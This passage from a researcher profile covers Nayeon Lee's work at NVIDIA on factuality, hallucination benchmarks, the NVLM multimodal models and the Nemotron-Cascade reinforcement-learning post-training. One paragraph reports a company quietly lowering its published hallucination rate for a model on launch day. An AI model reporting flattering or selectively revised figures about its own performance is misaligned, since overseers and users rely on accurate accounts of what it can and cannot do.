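| 1.3 billion, TopicPrefix | Nucleus | 34.4% | 0.84 | 0.3% |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Nucleus | 31.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 23.6% | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| 530 billion, original | Nucleus | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 530 billion, both changes | Nucleus | 18.3% | 0.68 | 0.1% |
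| 530 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 14.5% | 0.33 | 0.2% |

The main result is the fall from 33.3% to 14.5% in the largest model. Training accounts for 15 of those 18.8 points. The new sampling method contributed the other 3.8 but cut diversity from 0.68 to 0.33, which is a large loss for most kinds of writing. A sample of 5,000 Wikipedia documents had a diversity of 0.767. Lee and her co-authors acknowledge the trade-off and recommend choosing the balance to suit the task.

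Which model is best sometimes depends on the metric. After the new training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower named-entity error than the original 530-billion-parameter model, but its entailment ratio was also lower, at 7.6% compared with 11.8%. The paper describes the final system's entailment ratio of 25.5% as the highest, although the original large model reached 31.94% with greedy decoding.

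TopicPrefix may also suit this test unusually well. It teaches a model to connect a title with the words of that Wikipedia article, and named-entity error then measures whether the names the model writes appear in that article. The improvement is probably real, since plain training on Wikipedia didn't produce it, but a test against another source would have been more convincing.

Lee co-authored a second NVIDIA paper from 2022, on parameter-efficient learning. Parameter-efficient methods adapt a large model to a task by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged.

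### Later tests of the sampling method

Two years later, Chang and colleagues at Amazon used FactualityPrompts to compare sampling methods. They found that factual-nucleus sampling beat ordinary nucleus sampling only when diversity was low, whereas the NVIDIA team had reported an advantage at every level of diversity they compared. The two groups used different models and measures of diversity, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the advantage seems narrower than the NVIDIA team's results suggested. Chang and colleagues also point out that errors may not cluster near the ends of sentences in some languages, or in computer code.

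Their own method, REAL sampling, sets the threshold from an estimate of how uncertain the model ought to be. Uncertainty is harmless at the start of a sentence, where many words could fit, but when the next word should name one of a film's few screenwriters, it suggests that the model lacks that information. Larger models are usually less uncertain, and a small additional model uses this trend to predict how uncertain an infinitely large one would be. If the actual model is much more uncertain than that, the method lowers the threshold.

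In one comparison at similar diversity, REAL sampling reduced named-entity error from 40.2% to 38.9%. Human judges preferred it to nucleus sampling for factuality in 26% of comparisons, preferred nucleus sampling in 20.5%, and rated the rest as ties. These are small gains. In some settings REAL sampling was slightly more factual than greedy decoding, so removing all randomness doesn't always give the fewest errors.

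### Factuality in current models

Declan Jackson and three co-authors introduced a newer test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Unlike FactualityPrompts, it measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. It consists of factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it answered only a fifth of all the questions wrongly.

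Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model with the lowest rate isn't necessarily the most knowledgeable, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page shows Argon with the lowest hallucination rate but Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%.

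Lee's finding about size still holds in part. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that factual recall correlated closely with model size. Gemini 3 Pro had the best recall at the time but a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that when it didn't produce the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

Companies' own figures can look very different. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model that month. It used a different test and leaves correct answers out of its calculation, so its figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

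## What has she worked on at NVIDIA since 2023?

Lee is an author of at least five NVIDIA papers published since she joined the company in August 2023. Three are about multimodal models, and the other two, from December 2025 and March 2026, are about models that reason at length before answering. She seems to have contributed most to NVLM (2024) and Nemotron-Cascade (2025), where the author lists mark her as an equal contributor.

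### Her group and collaborators

Lee probably works in Applied Deep Learning Research (ADLR), the group where she interned in 2022, though she doesn't name her current team on her home page. NVIDIA hosts NVLM's project site in ADLR's part of its research website, and her co-author Chankyu Lee lists the Nemotron-Cascade work under ADLR on his page.

Wei Ping, Mohammad Shoeybi and Bryan Catanzaro, who wrote the factuality paper with her during that internship, also co-wrote NVLM and both Nemotron-Cascade papers. Ping led all three projects. Zihan Liu and Wenliang Dai, two other colleagues, had already published with her in Hong Kong. In September 2023, a month after she started at NVIDIA, she and Dai released a survey of social bias in vision-language models with Fung's group. Lee was first author, according to dblp, and the survey links her doctoral work on bias to the multimodal models that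 followed. Ping, Boxin Wang and Zhuolin Yang are on all five of her NVIDIA papers from this period.

### NVLM: joining images to a language model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so a picture must be converted into a similar sequence before the model can use it. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on two existing models: InternViT-6B, a vision encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a text model from Alibaba. The system cuts a picture into up to six square tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole. The encoder produces 1,024 image tokens for each tile and for the thumbnail, and merging neighboring tokens in groups of four reduces each set to 256. A picture with six tiles therefore becomes 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens, including the thumbnail.

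The team compared three ways of connecting these tokens to the text model:

- NVLM-D puts all the image tokens into the same sequence as the words. This is simple, but the sequence gets long and training is slow.
- NVLM-X keeps them out of the sequence. Extra layers, known as cross-attention, let the text model draw on the image tokens while it processes the words.
- NVLM-H is a hybrid. The thumbnail goes into the sequence, and the detailed tiles go through cross-attention.

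The table compares them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The training speeds are for smaller versions with 34 billion parameters.

| | NVLM-D | NVLM-X | NVLM-H | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed (samples per second) | 28.8 | 50.6 | 36.2 | – |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 69.1 |
| Math with images (MathVista) | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 63.8 |
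| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 853 | 828 | 831 | 736 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 92.8 |
| Change in text-only average after image training | +4.3 | +2.5 | +2.7 | unknown |

NVLM-D was the best at reading text and documents, and NVLM-H was slightly better at reasoning about images. Dai and colleagues call the models "frontier-class", which fits the reading scores better than the MMMU scores, where GPT-4o was about nine points ahead. They also trained the models on the training sets of several benchmarks, including DocVQA. They suspect that competitors did the same, but couldn't confirm it.

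Cutting an image into tiles helped the model read text but slightly lowered its MMMU score, perhaps because nothing in the sequence marked where one tile ended and the next began. The team put a short text label, such as "tile 1", before each tile. In a test with the 34-billion-parameter NVLM-D, the labels raised the OCRBench score from 728 to 806 and the MMMU score from 50.0 to 52.0. Numbered labels worked better than labels giving each tile's coordinates.

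The improvement on text-only tests was unusual. Two open competitors, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL 2, had lost more than six points after image training. Dai and colleagues credit the high-quality text and the large amount of math with images that they included in the training. Most of NVLM-D's gain came from one math test, on which its score rose from 59.7 to 73.1, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. The researchers didn't train the text model on the added text alone, so it is hard to tell whether the images helped.

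### Cosmos-Reason1 and Nemotron Nano V2 VL

*Cosmos-Reason1* (Azzolini, Bai et al., 2025) describes two models for robots and self-driving cars. The models take video as input and reason in words about what is physically possible or what to do next. In one exercise they judge whether a clip is running forward or backward, and in another whether a robot has finished its task. The contributor statement lists Lee among 36 core contributors. It credits her with training the base vision-language models, with Boxin Wang, Yang and Ping, and evaluating the reasoning models, with three others. The smaller model started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, so her training work was presumably on the larger one, which has 56 billion parameters and processes images much as NVLM-D does.

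Nemotron Nano V2 VL is a 12-billion-parameter model for reading documents and understanding long videos. Deshmukh, Chumachenko and colleagues (2025) found in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* that training on images and video substantially lowered the model's coding score, even though they included text examples. They recovered the loss by adding a training stage with a million coding examples. Lee is 24th of about a hundred authors, right after Ping, Boxin Wang and Yang. The four may have worked together again, but her part in the work is unknown.

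### Nemotron-Cascade: one skill at a time

Lee's work on reasoning models is about post-training, which turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. (The Lee in second place is Chankyu Lee. Nayeon Lee is third.)

They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. Most of the answers came from versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that served as the teacher. Five stages of reinforcement learning followed, each for one domain. In these stages the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model gives each a reward. The training then uses

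A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r_i is the reward for answer i. Suppose two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less. If all eight are right, or all wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing, so the team filtered out most math problems of this kind.

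The stages differ mainly in how the reward works:

1. **Human feedback.** A separate 72-billion-parameter reward model scores each answer. It had learned from 82,000 pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. For scores r_A and r_B, it estimates the chance that people prefer answer A as exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance.
2. **Instruction following.** A program checks requirements such as "write a summary within 300 words". A terrible summary can pass that check, so for the 14B model the team combined it with the reward model. An answer that breaks a rule earns 0, and one that follows them all earns between 1 and 2, depending on its quality.
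3. **Mathematics.** The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The limit on the length of the reasoning rises during this stage, to 40,000 tokens.
4. **Code.** A program earns 1 only if it passes every test for the problem.
5. **Software engineering.** The model repairs bugs in real software. Another model judges how closely each repair resembles the human one, because running every repair would be slow. This can penalize a correct repair that takes a different approach.

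The table shows the 14B model's results across the stages. ArenaHard estimates how much people would like the answers, IFEval tests instruction following, AIME is a math competition, LiveCodeBench (LCB) v6 has programming problems, and SWE-bench has bugs from real software.

| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LCB v6 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.9 | 69.8 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
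| Human feedback | 93.1 | 56.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Instruction following | 90.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | 89.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Code | 89.8 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| Software engineering | 89.5 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 43.1 |
| Teacher (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 95.1 | 84.1 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 57.6 |

The final model scored 74.6 on LiveCodeBench v6, against 73.3 for a teacher almost fifty times its size. The lead is about six of the 454 problems, but the model also beat the teacher on three other sets of programming problems. The teacher scored higher on the other four tests in the table.

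The human feedback stage contributed 9.2 of the 11.5 points gained in programming, although its prompts included no competitive programming. Wang and colleagues explain that the model had been writing long, repetitive reasoning, and human feedback made it more concise. The tests limit each answer to 64,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from finishing within the limit rather than from better programming.

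The team also tested the 14B model on the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 343.37 points, enough for a silver medal. It had up to 50 official submissions per problem and used the judge's feedback to revise its programs.

### Why the order matters

The stages run from general skills to specialized ones. The team first tried putting mathematics and code before human feedback, but found that a model that was already concise started the math stage with better scores and needed fewer training steps. Mathematics comes before code because it improves general reasoning and makes later training more stable. For the 8B model, which can answer either immediately or after reasoning, putting instruction following before human feedback gave much worse results.

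Training a model on one subject after another often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why this rarely happened here. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies fixed answers, and the training data no longer includes examples from earlier subjects unless someone adds them back. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. Behaviors it learned earlier keep appearing in those answers, and they persist as long as they still earn rewards. The rewards also overlap, since accurate and concise answers help in every domain. The team also kept the prompts for different stages apart. When they left math problems in the human-feedback stage, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%.

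The table mostly supports them. Training on mathematics, code or software engineering barely changed the scores in the other two, but training on human feedback cut the IFEval score by more than 13 points, and the ArenaHard score fell from 93.1 to 89.5 over the later stages. Human feedback and instruction following can conflict because people may like an answer that ignores a word limit. Wang and colleagues don't compare their method with training the same model on all domains at once, so it is unclear how much separating the domains helps.

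### Nemotron-Cascade 2

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of which are active for any one token. They moved the instruction-following stage of training to the start and the human feedback stage to the middle. With their new reward model, human feedback hardly affected instruction following, but the reverse was still a problem. They concluded that the best order depends on the model, so the earlier paper's sequence isn't a general rule.

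They also found that forgetting got worse as they added more kinds of training. Their remedy was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and a teacher grades every token. The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, each the best at something: one for mathematics, one for human preferences and one for a mix of other skills. For each token y_t, the training signal is

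a_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. This method provides much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives one reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

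On hard prompts from a newer version of ArenaHard, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 training steps, while human-feedback training reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The comparison favors distillation because the 52 steps don't include the human-feedback training that one of its teachers had already gone through.

The finished model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It solved the first five problems and scored no points on the sixth. It wrote many proofs, checked them and refined the best over several rounds. Jiafan He, a co-author who won gold at the 2015 olympiad, graded the solutions, except for a long geometry proof that the team left to an AI grader. He noted unnecessary steps and small typographical errors.

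The model was weaker at knowledge and at agent tasks, which require using tools over many steps. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba released a few weeks earlier.

| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.8 | 85.3 |
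| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| Agent in customer service (τ²-Bench) | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Agent at a command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| Agent repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.2 | 69.2 |

Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to improve pretraining on knowledge and do more reinforcement learning on agent tasks. This kind of post-training seems to work best when a program can check the answer.

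### Safety data and alignment

Both papers describe some safety training. Wang and colleagues put safety examples into the fine-tuning data and chose human-feedback prompts partly to make the model less harmful. Yang and colleagues included about 4,000 examples of refusing unsafe requests among more than 25 million fine-tuning examples, and added artificial safety prompts to the human-feedback stage.

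Neither team's main results include a test of whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. Both teams use "alignment" as a heading for ArenaHard and tests of instruction following. In AI safety, the word usually means, more broadly, that a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, and a high ArenaHard score is weak evidence of that. The first team's reward model scored 93.92 out of 100 on safety, but its ability to judge safe answers doesn't guarantee that the finished model will give them.

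### How much of this work is hers?

| Paper | Date | People listed | Lee's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLM | September 2024 | 10 | One of five equal contributors |
| Cosmos-Reason1 | March 2025 | 52 | Core contributor: base-model training and evaluation |
| Nemotron Nano V2 VL | November 2025 | About 100 | Author, role unknown |
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | 12 | One of ten equal technical contributors |
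| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | 17 | Author, but not one of six equal contributors |

Her place in the author lists is a limited guide to her contribution. NVLM lists her second because its equal contributors, apart from Ping, are in alphabetical order by surname, and Nemotron-Cascade orders names alphabetically by first name. Only the Cosmos-Reason1 statement links her to particular tasks, so it would be wrong to credit her personally with the tile labels in NVLM or any one stage of Cascade RL. Equal contribution still suggests a substantial share of the work.

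Her role in Nemotron-Cascade 2 was probably smaller. She is listed thirteenth, and the equal contributors are Yang, Liu, Yang Chen, Dai, Boxin Wang and Ping. Nayeon Lee and three others, including Chankyu Lee, were equal contributors to the earlier paper but not to this one. They may have moved to other projects. Chankyu Lee says he has since extended this kind of work to NVIDIA's main Nemotron models, but there is no similar account from Nayeon Lee.

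### Her present role

Lee is probably still a research scientist at NVIDIA, though she gave that title in October 2023. Her Hugging Face profile lists no job title, and there seems to be no newer public profile. She could easily have been promoted or changed teams since then without any public record of it.

The March 2026 paper is the latest sign of her work at NVIDIA. It doesn't prove she still worked there that month, since papers can appear after an author has left, as her 2024 study of political bias did. Her name also appears in the references of *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, an NVIDIA paper from April 2026, but only because that paper cites Nemotron Nano V2 VL.
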